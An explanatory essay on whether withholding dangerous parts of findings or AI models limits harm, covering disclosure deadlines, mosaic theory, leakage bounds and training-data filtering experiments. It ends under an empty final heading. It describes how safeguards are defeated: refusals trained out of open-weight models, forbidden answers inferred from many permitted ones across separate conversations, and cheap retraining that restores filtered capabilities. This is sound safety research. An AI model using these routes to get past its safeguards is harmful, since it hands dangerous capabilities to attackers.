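# Does withholding the dangerous part limit harm when the released parts can be put back together?

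## What partial release is and what it is meant to prevent

Partial release means publishing part of a finding, tool or model while withholding the part that would most help someone cause harm. For example, a software maker ships a fix for a flaw, while the researcher who found the flaw keeps the attack code private. A biology journal prints the result of an experiment without the methods, as a US advisory board recommended in 2011 for two papers on H5N1 bird flu. An AI company sells a model to the public with its strongest hacking abilities blocked.

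The material in all these cases is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Keeping everything secret would deprive users of the fix, other laboratories of a result they can build on, and network defenders of the capable model. Partial release is meant to reduce these losses. Its weakness is that the released parts usually reveal something about the withheld part (the detail, data, code or ability that the releaser keeps back). A fix shows where the flaw was, and a published result shows any competent laboratory that the experiment works.

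### Forms of withholding

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat disclosure as a spectrum between full publication and silence, along which a releaser can change what to share, with whom and when. The usual forms of withholding are these:

| Form | What the releaser keeps back | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Removing details | Methods, data or working attack code, while the result itself goes out | Everyone outside the original team, sometimes with exceptions for trusted readers |
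| Delay | All technical content, until a date or an event such as a fix | Everyone except those who can repair the problem |
| Staged release | Larger versions of a model, or wider access to it, until earlier steps have gone well | The general public, or everyone outside a first small group |
| Tiered access | The most dangerous part only, with no end date | Anyone whom the releaser has not checked |
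| Data filtering | Knowledge that the model never acquires, because the developer removes chosen material from its training data | Everyone, legitimate users included |
| Blocking certain answers | Outputs only, since the model still has the ability | Users who cannot get around the block |

Data filtering and blocking can look identical to a user, who gets no answer either way. They differ in whether the model has the dangerous ability. The AI company Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in 2026, as the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 rejects high-risk requests in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity and directs users to a weaker model. The public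 model therefore has the dangerous ability, but safeguards block access to it.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users can train the refusals out of such a model and that the developer cannot recall the copies. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more likely to remain effective after a download because the model learns less of that material, though the same report warns that developers make mistakes in choosing what to remove and have trouble filtering at scale.

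The meaning of "staged release" has changed. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the time between stages as time to study harms and watch for malicious use. The term now often means letting a growing number of people use a model that stays on the developer's servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) rightly distinguishes the two, because a developer who finds a problem while widening access to a hosted model can still update or shut down every copy, but can't do so after publishing the parameters.

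### The 90-day deadline

Software security has the most established practice of partial release, and AI developers have borrowed from it. OpenAI called the GPT-2 rollout "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this phrase comes from debates about software flaws.

This routine is now usually called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the countdown to a deadline begins. During the embargo, an agreed period in which those who know of the flaw keep it secret, the maker writes and tests a fix. The finder publishes the details after the fix is out or when the deadline passes, depending on the policy. The deadline is meant to make makers work quickly.

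The common deadline has been 90 days. Security Magazine reported that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, said around the start of 2020 that makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within that time. In 2021 the team added up to 30 days after a timely fix to allow for the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on affected systems. Throughout, the team withheld the details that would help an attacker write an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw.

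Project Zero ended that arrangement in November 2026 by dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, and will shorten this to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so the extra month mainly gave users a false sense of secrecy. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own 90-day period to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027.

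The two organisations agree that 90 days is too long, but they disagree about what to do once a fix is out. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company still waits about 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. If Silvanovich is right about how much a fix reveals, that wait protects people mostly from attackers who lack the newer tools. Neither announcement includes figures that would settle the matter.

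### Uplift and baseline

A release does harm only by letting people do more than they could with what was already available. That increase is called uplift, and the baseline is what a person could have done without the release. AI developers have written this idea into their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for weapons risk, which depends on whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools. The developer proposes to measure this with controlled trials that compare a group using the model with a group working without it, but never states how large a difference would count as material.

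Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the same reasoning to open-weight models and call it marginal risk. They note that these models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is on the internet, so an accurate answer is by itself weak evidence of danger. They checked seven published analyses of how people might misuse open models and found six incomplete as evidence of added risk.

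Withholding matters only if the missing part is hard to get by another route, and how hard that is depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers whom a publication helps because they can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Which attackers fall inside the zone depends on what the releaser withholds. Leaving out the code mostly hinders less skilled attackers, since an expert can rewrite it from the paper. Leaving out a trained model's parameters hinders those who cannot afford the computing power to train their own. Of these options, only withholding the central insight does much to hinder highly capable people who were close to discovering it.

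Researchers disagree about whether the baseline should include other people's publications. They often defend a risky paper on the grounds that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release may add an acceptable amount of risk over the previous ones while the total rises substantially. But a researcher predicting what a single act of withholding will achieve has to count the rival paper, because attackers will read it. Leaving such papers out of the baseline is better for choosing a norm. Arguments about openness often switch between these two baselines.

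### How secrecy ends

A withheld part can stop being withheld in four ways: someone rebuilds it, someone else discovers it, another source supplies it, or it leaks.

Rebuilding means recovering the withheld part, or an equivalent, from the released parts and other available material. A common example is working out an attack from a software fix. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume no delay between fix and attack. In AI, someone with access to a hosted model can build something like it through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's outputs. Formal models, as well as experiments, can help establish how much the released parts reveal in principle.

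People can discover a flaw independently, without any released parts. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery of the same software flaws as AI models improve, because different models increasingly turn up the same bugs. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers could become similarly productive.

Another source, such as a competitor, a foreign laboratory or a seller, can supply what a company withholds. If a company blocks an ability in its own model, a rival can still release a comparable model without the block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. This lead is only a rough guide to how long a withheld ability stays scarce, because general benchmarks do not measure the dangerous abilities directly.

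Withheld parameters can also leak, including through theft. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the parameters later. Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. No theft of a closed model's parameters had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

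Only rebuilding the withheld part from the released parts counts against partial release in particular, because independent discovery, leaks and a rival's release would defeat complete silence just as well. These routes also call for different remedies. If attackers are rebuilding, the releaser should publish less or publish different parts. If they are making the discovery themselves, withholding more will not help, but a faster repair might. Leaks are a reason for better security and fewer recipients. A single developer can do almost nothing about a rival's release. Knowing that an attack used a withheld technique is not enough to tell which route the attacker took, so many case histories are harder to interpret than they first appear.

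People can also rebuild withheld material from very little. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details because a prepared developer can work them out. Sometimes just showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, is enough to encourage imitators. He also describes attention hazards. An adversary has a huge number of ways to do harm, and drawing attention to the potent ones shortens the search even if every fact was already public. Visible efforts to conceal information can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is worth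 having.

On this view an announcement is one of the released parts, however carefully its author strips out the detail. Project Zero has been testing such announcements since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker, the affected product and the date the deadline expires, so that companies that build on the product can prepare. Willis (2025) says this will not help attackers, because the team releases no technical details, demonstration code or anything else it believes would materially help anyone find the flaw. That is a judgment about degree, since the notice does reveal that a named product has a serious, unfixed flaw, though any large product has such flaws and attackers already assume so. AI-assisted search makes this harder to judge, because it makes a hint both easier to follow up and less necessary.

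### Stopping harm and delaying it

People who withhold something usually want to delay its release, and few expect it to stay hidden for good. The delay is useful if somebody uses the time. The software embargo is the clearest case, because a maker can often produce a fix in weeks and send it out automatically. When Project Zero consulted software makers about shorter deadlines, their main concern was that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that delay is less useful than it used to be, but still sees enough short-term benefit to phase the change in over more than a year.

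Other fields have no such fix. Shevlane and Dafoe recall a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine, so publishing how to make such a virus more dangerous gives defenders little to work with. In these fields, delaying publication mostly delays the harm. That still has value, but with no fix to wait for, there is no natural date to publish, and long secrecy is easier to defend than it is for software.

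Withholding an AI model can also delay defenders for longer than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, distil it or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software has none of those options. Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. In Commey's hypothetical example, defenders take an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

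Withholding can still be useful against everyone else, though it may stop some people and only slow others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that when hosting sites remove a dangerous model, many casual wrongdoers face a significant barrier, while motivated ones find a copy elsewhere. Whether that is a good result depends on which group would have done more damage.

### What would show that withholding works

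Evidence that partial release limits harm has to come from a comparison. Comparing it with full release tests whether holding something back helped, while comparing it with no release tests whether publishing the rest did damage. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that the added risk of openly releasing an AI model can be measured against the world as it stands or against a more restricted release, and that the restricted release deserves the same scrutiny because its safeguards may be poor.

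Suppose a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw without attack code, and attackers start exploiting the flaw a week later. We would need to compare it with similar flaws whose finders published attack code to learn whether withholding the code delayed the attacks. Learning whether the fix itself alerted the attackers would require a comparison with similar flaws that were not disclosed over the same period, some of which attackers will have found anyway. Similarly, a year without misuse after a redacted paper is equally consistent with the redaction having worked and with nobody having tried to misuse the research.

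## Theory: when released parts give away the withheld one

How much a partial release gives away depends on how its parts relate to the withheld part and to one another. At one extreme, a person can hold all but one of the needed pieces and still know nothing about the secret. Ordinary knowledge is closer to the other extreme, where each piece rules out some possibilities and enough pieces leave only one answer.

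### Splitting a secret safely

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but no five can. This takes 462 padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number no longer than the secret itself.

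The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. To let any two people recover the secret number, someone draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one point on the line. Any two of them can then draw the line and read off the secret. One point alone doesn't help, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

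Shamir makes this exact by keeping only the remainders after division by a prime number. Take the prime 11, the secret 7 and a random slope of 3. The first person gets 7 + 3 = 10, and the second gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would give the first person a 10, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Only a secret of 7 and a slope of 3 fit both numbers. At any threshold, someone who is one piece short learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have.

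Scientific findings usually can't be split this way. If they could, withholding one piece would be perfectly safe. Each of Shamir's pieces reveals nothing because it is a random number, useless by itself, while people publish part of a finding because that part is useful. Whatever makes it useful, such as the repair in a software fix, usually connects it with the withheld part. With Shamir's scheme, the owner can also replace the pieces without changing the secret, and stolen old pieces won't combine with the new ones. Nobody can replace a published fact in this way, so a detail from one paper will still fit with a detail from another ten years later.

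### How hints add up

Suppose a secret is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. A releaser publishes ten facts about it, each of which answers a separate yes-or-no question and rules out half of the remaining candidates. The first fact leaves 512, so the chance of a correct guess rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%. After five facts 32 candidates remain, after nine there are two, and the tenth identifies the secret. None of the ten looks revealing, and each supplies one bit of information. Since the releaser could have published them in any order, no particular fact gave the secret away.

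A reviewer who looked at each fact separately would approve all ten. If the reviewer kept count, they might stop the tenth, but readers would still have only two candidates left. Withholding three facts would leave eight candidates.

Whether eight candidates is a lot depends on how hard each one is to test. A computer program might test eight in a second, while eight laboratory experiments might take a year. Each withheld bit doubles the number of attempts an attacker may need, but the same amount of redaction can give almost no protection in one field and be a serious obstacle in another.

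Real facts rarely divide this neatly. Two papers often report much the same thing, so the second adds little. Some facts reveal more together than separately, as Shamir's pieces do. Most releases fall between these cases, and the releaser usually has no list of candidates to count.

### Classifying a compilation

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that the separate items do not. That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, which include damage to national security that the official can identify or describe.

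In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at a US Department of Energy site, objects to classifying compilations at all, because an adversary who can obtain the separate items can also put them together. He argues that if a compilation reveals a secret, officials made their mistake earlier, when they left every item in it unclassified. He relies on what some classifiers call the keystone principle: nobody should be able to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified, so at least one key part has to stay secret. In choosing that part, officials should assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related material already released.

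This is good advice for partial release in general, but it is hard to follow when no part is special. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. It is harder to say whether a list of 23 locations should be classified, or a list of 499. For shipping and production records, a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin quoted by Quist advises classifying enough individual records that nobody can assemble a revealing number from the rest. This sets a threshold like Shamir's, except that each record gives something away even before anyone reaches the threshold. It also means keeping many harmless records secret.

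Another of Quist's arguments is weaker. He reasons that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them together do no damage either, just as any number of zeros adds up to zero. This assumes that damage is additive, but Shamir's pieces do no damage individually and reveal the whole secret when enough of them are combined.

One dispute in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a case that Quist discusses, was whether a releaser can prevent people from collecting the parts. An Army regulation described a single unit's resource ratings as unclassified, but a reporter had asked for the ratings of all 168 major US Army combat units. The trial court ordered their release, observing that different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The Army had said that it would notice such an attempt early and refuse, but the court was not convinced. The appeals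 court reversed on other grounds. In Quist's reading, it relied mostly on the Army's statements that it had always considered the ratings classified, and on the Army's quick revision of the regulation to say so. A releaser can notice piecemeal requests only if it controls each release and can tell who is asking for what. A journal cannot do this after publication. An AI company can try, but only if it can link one person's accounts.

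Quist also rejects an exception for compilations that would take an adversary great effort to produce. His reasons come largely from copyright and trade-secret law, where originality usually counts for more than labour. They apply poorly to a releaser who is trying to delay harm, because the length of the delay depends on the adversary's effort. He acknowledges that officials do classify scientific data when publication would save an adversary substantial work, and that the Manhattan Project used 15 person-years as a guideline. Automated searching has since made public facts easier to compile, so such an exception would now cover fewer compilations than in 1991.

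### Mosaic theory as a reason for secrecy

American lawyers call the same idea the mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated its 1980 comparison of a piece of intelligence to a jigsaw piece, which may help fit other pieces together even when it is not obviously important itself. The court also described a 1982 article by the director of the FBI about a test called "Operation Mosaic". The article reviewed how people could learn about informants and investigations by combining records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) with later releases or their own knowledge.

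In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) observes that nobody disputes the mosaic theory as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen, then a law student, examined that use in a 2005 Yale Law Journal note. In the abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong and that invite abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

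In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said that any harmless fact might become dangerous next to some other fact, so the argument extends to practically everything. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the government need only suggest that some unknown adversary could use the information in some unknown way. His worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without considering what any individual hearing might reveal. He knew of only one FOIA case that the government had lost after making the argument. In that case, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that delay notice to the target. The court did its own analysis, found the danger unconvincing and ordered the release.

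In a later dispute, the FBI overreached in response to a real problem. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the bureau answer "none found" in a few sensitive cases where it does have records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016) that the FBI feared a shrewd requester could identify those cases from the notes its staff make while searching. Withholding only the sensitive notes might not help, since the refusal itself could mark them as sensitive. The bureau therefore withheld all search notes from the previous 25 years for requests that sought investigative files. The court rejected this policy as inconsistent with FOIA, and the FBI returned with a version that the court's 2017 opinion in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* calls "targeted". FOIA Advisor (2017) reported that the judge then allowed the FBI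 to withhold search notes case by case, where release could help someone build a revealing mosaic.

The case-by-case standard is also the better one for partial release. Someone who wants to withhold a harmless-looking detail should be able to name what it would combine with, what a reader could then infer, and who could make that inference. Otherwise, the mosaic theory would justify withholding anything. Stating the inference publicly could give it away, so a reviewer has to hear it in private.

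### Measuring what an answer leaks

An AI company faces the compilation problem whenever a user can ask more than one question. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that blocking every explicitly dangerous answer does not solve it, because a user may be able to infer the forbidden answer from permitted ones. They therefore measure how far the permitted answers change the user's belief. If the user gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of p0 beforehand and p afterwards, then:

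leakage = p × log(p / p0)

With natural logarithms, leakage is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Suppose a question has four possible answers and an uninformed user gives each a probability of 0.25. If the model's replies raise the user's probability for the correct answer to 0.90, the leakage is 0.90 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 nats. If the replies made the user certain of the correct answer, the leakage would be log(4), or about 1.39 nats.

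The p in front of the logarithm gives more weight to changes that leave the user confident. Rises from 0.001 to 0.009 and from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but after the smaller one the user will still almost certainly not choose the right answer. Multiplying by p makes the larger rise count a hundred times as much. The p0 is a baseline for what the user knew beforehand, so an expert who is already 90% sure can gain at most about 0.11 nats from replies that would take a novice to certainty.

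A developer could set a limit, epsilon (ε), on the expected leakage from any single answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage over k exchanges is then at most k × ε, plus a term for the dependence between the answers. Shamir's pieces show why the bound needs that term. Each piece alone leaks nothing, so k × ε is zero, and all the leakage comes from the dependence between the pieces. The term is zero under some conditions, for example if every answer is fully determined by one true fact the model has learned.

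Even then, the bound soon becomes too loose to protect anything. If ε is 0.1 nats, one answer can move a belief from 0.25 to about 0.34, and 50 answers can reveal up to 5 nats. Settling the four-way question takes only 1.39 nats, which the bound exceeds at the fourteenth answer. From then on, limiting each answer to 0.1 nats guarantees nothing about the series. The 50 answers might still reveal very little, because the bound is only a maximum and many answers will overlap or be irrelevant. To keep the total for 50 answers below the 1.15 nats of the earlier example, ε would have to be under 0.023.

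The developer can't become stricter as the questions accumulate. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a user can open separate conversations, so the limit on one answer cannot depend on earlier answers. The trial court made the same point about the Army ratings, but with new requesters instead of new conversations.

Strict limits also make the model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple safeguard that sometimes gives the real answer and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. To stay within a leakage limit of ε, it can give the real answer with a probability of at most ε divided by the highest expected leakage from any one answer. If that leakage is 1.39 nats and ε is 0.1, the model answers about 7% of the time, and its expected usefulness falls to about 7% of what it was. With ε at 0.023, both figures are under 2%.

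Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all safeguards, including cleverer ones that might do better. When a legitimate user wants to learn something, the usefulness of an answer can't exceed ε plus a measure of how separate the user's question is from the dangerous one and a measure of how much the answer strengthens an adversary's belief in harmless conclusions. The limit therefore mainly affects people who work close to the forbidden subject. A vaccine researcher could get much less useful answers, while someone asking about poetry would lose nothing. The theorem does not establish how large these losses are for any actual model.

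Glukhov and colleagues took their approach from privacy research. Organisations used to anonymise data by removing names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining attributes could still identify people, especially when linked with other data. Differential privacy addresses this mathematically by adding controlled noise, so that no one person's data changes the results much. The problem of withholding dangerous information is similar, but the remedy looks less promising there, because an average is still useful with a little noise, whereas an engineer has little use for a technical answer that is usually blank.

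The guarantee also requires a list of forbidden answers and an assumption about what adversaries already believe. Nobody has a complete list for biology or computer security. The guarantee doesn't cover combinations the developer never thought of, just as a classification guide fails when its author misses an inference.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Defenders also learn from a release, and Shevlane and Dafoe describe what determines whether they or attackers gain more. Attackers gain most if they are in the "Goldilocks zone", meaning they can use the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves or got it from other attackers. They can sometimes exploit defensive knowledge too, for example by using the design of a detection system to avoid detection. Similar considerations apply to defenders, but people must also work on a solution, the solution must work,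 and it must reach everyone at risk.

Most of these points favour publishing software flaws. New flaws appear constantly, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well know about it already. Defenders can also respond quickly, because a fix usually removes the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a flaw, at least after giving the maker time to prepare, often helps defenders more than attackers.

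In biology, publishing can help attackers more than defenders. Defenders may be unable to develop a vaccine, as they still are for HIV. Biological discoveries are also harder to make independently, so a paper may give an attacker knowledge he could not have gained otherwise. The case for publishing is stronger where researchers could develop a treatment in reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of knowledge that helps only one side is the design of a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a bunker against nuclear attack.

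That example suggests that partial release should focus on removing details that attackers need and defenders don't, more than on removing as much detail as possible. It is easy to publish advice about shelters without revealing a centrifuge design. The separation is much harder in software, because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and the maker can't withhold the fix without leaving everyone exposed.

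Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detection helps less than it might, because when the detector for Grover, a model that writes fake news, was used to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so net harm to security is not by itself a reason to withhold research.

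The framework lists what a releaser should consider but assigns no weights. It cannot settle, for example, whether AI tools strengthen the case for withholding by making hints easier to follow up, or weaken it by making hints less necessary. That question is empirical, and the answer may differ depending on whether the flaw has a fix.

### What a delay is worth

A simple model with invented numbers can show when slowing attackers down helps. Suppose a maker releases a fix, and every two weeks users install it on half of the systems that still lack it. After t weeks, the share of systems still exposed is (1/2)^(t/2). If withholding the attack code delays the first attacks by six weeks, 12.5% of systems are still exposed when they begin. If attackers need only three days to work out the attack from the fix, about 86% are still exposed.

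The result depends as much on the speed of repair as on the length of the delay:

| Delay before attacks begin | Half of the remaining systems fixed every two weeks | Half fixed every three days | As in the two-week case, but one system in ten never fixed | No fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 86% exposed | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Two weeks | 50% | 4% | 55% | 100% |
| Six weeks | 12.5% | Under 0.01% | 21% | 100% |

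When owners repair their systems quickly, even a three-day delay protects half of the systems. If some owners never install the fix, extending the delay helps less and less, because their systems will be exposed whenever the attacks come. If there is no fix, a delay only postpones the harm.

The model so far assumes that withholding attack code does not affect how quickly people install the fix, but publishing the code might frighten them into hurrying. Suppose that after publication attacks begin at once, but half of the remaining systems get the fix each week, rather than half every two weeks. Each system is then exposed to attack for about 1.4 weeks on average. If withholding the code delays attackers by six weeks, the average is about 0.4 weeks. If it delays them by three days, the average is about 2.5 weeks, which is worse than publishing everything. On these numbers, withholding is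 better only if it delays attackers by more than two weeks.

This is one way to state the disagreement between people who favour full disclosure of software flaws and those who favour withholding the details. They may share the same aim and differ only about how long attackers need and how much publicity speeds up repair. The model leaves out attackers who already knew of the flaw. They can attack from the start under either policy, so only faster repair reduces the harm they do.

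### From information to action

Information theory measures what the released parts determine, which can be far more than anyone can work out from them. RSA, a widely used encryption method, publishes a number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. That number determines both primes, so by a purely informational measure they are already disclosed. RSA is still useful because finding the primes of a large enough number takes too much computation. A withheld scientific detail may likewise follow from published facts and still be safe for years because it is hard to derive. It may stop being safe without any new release if someone finds a better method.

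The examples also give the attacker an easy starting point. Shamir's participants know that they hold pieces of a secret and how the pieces fit together, and the reader of the ten hints knows that they are hints. In a real literature, the ten useful facts are scattered among many irrelevant ones, some of them wrong, and the reader may not know which question to ask. Quist's ideal reader is an expert who knows everything already released. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to classify, but it poorly describes most people who might want to do harm.

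A person who has assembled the parts must still act on them. Under Glukhov and colleagues' formula, a user who becomes certain of the right answer has gained the maximum amount of information, whether or not he can use it. Someone may know which of four laboratory methods works but be unable to carry it out because he lacks the equipment or the hands-on skill that papers don't convey. Only trials with people can establish how often that stops them. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who can test guesses learns from each failure, and no releaser can limit what he learns from his own experiments.

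## Experiments that leave dangerous material out of a model's training

Researchers can test the effect of withholding dangerous material more directly with AI models than with papers, since nobody can publish a paper both with and without a dangerous paragraph and compare the results. They train two models of the same design on the same amount of data, but leave the dangerous material out of one. Any difference in what the two can do afterwards is the effect of withholding. The researchers can then train the filtered model on the missing material and see how much of it the model needs to catch up, which shows how hard it is to rebuild the missing capability. Comparing the models on unrelated tasks shows what legitimate users lose.

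These experiments also test whether the released parts reveal the withheld one. A filtered model is trained on everything except the removed material, rather like Quist's ideal reader, who knows everything officials have already released. If the rest of the literature implied the missing facts and the model could infer them, it would score as well as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

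Several leading AI developers say that they filter harmful content out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none of them had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers trained to test filtering.

### Language models without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A first screen flagged any document that contained two or more terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder filter sent some flagged documents to a second screen, a small language model trained to classify documents by topic, and kept those that it cleared. The screening took less than 1% of the computing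 used for training. To give every model the same amount of text, the researchers repeated some permitted documents when training on filtered data.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that is close to weapons-relevant knowledge. Such tests are easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored above chance on the multiple-choice version, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

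So the models did not work out the missing facts from the remaining nine-tenths of the documents. A model that reasons better might work out more from the same documents. The unfiltered model was not an expert either, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the original questions.

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on biology of the kind they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, usually fail within a few hundred rounds of such retraining. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 rounds and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as long as the best of the earlier safeguards tested alongside them. Retraining on unrelated text quickly broke those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because the earlier safeguards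 only hide what a model has learned.

Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied to it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. This matters for any model that can search the web. The researchers argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires someone to find and combine many. Adding one of the earlier safeguards to the filtered models made them much worse at using supplied passages, though no combination withstood the strongest attack in the study.

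Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of material than others. Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of documents. They suggest that abuse, by contrast, requires no precise knowledge, and that a model may have to recognise abuse to avoid it. Their hypothesis fits the results so far.

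### Ten times better and still cheap to undo

A safeguard that lasts ten times as long as others can still be easy to remove if the others take almost no effort to remove. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as the attack used. An attacker only has to add the missing subject, because the model already learned language and general science in its original training.

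In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full attack of this kind takes close to ten hours on a single high-end AI chip, or about $50, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training material and knows how to use it.

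O'Brien and colleagues largely concede that computing is not much of an obstacle, since someone who can run 100 rounds of retraining can almost certainly run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be the training material. Another team spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed, and they guess that a good collection for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. A truly dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble. They add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection affects what a model learns from it.

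How much advantage filtering gives also depends on how it is done. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing a leading method for making a finished model forget. Removing individual words and phrases raised this to about 13 times. The finer filter catches medical passages inside documents about something else and discards less of the harmless text around them.

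Developers can also use some of the material they remove to push a model away from the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), again using medicine, filtered the training data and then applied this method at intervals throughout training. It did little damage to general ability, though biology suffered somewhat more. At about one billion parameters, retraining needed 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone, or 2.1 million tokens instead of about 100,000. But 2.1 million tokens is only roughly as much text as 17 novels, so the increase would hardly hinder a determined attacker.

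Matching the unfiltered model's score on medical text did not restore every skill at once. When the attack ended, the model trained this way still did worse on medical questions than the model that was only filtered. These figures therefore estimate when one score recovers, and a particular skill may take longer.

### Protein models with and without viruses

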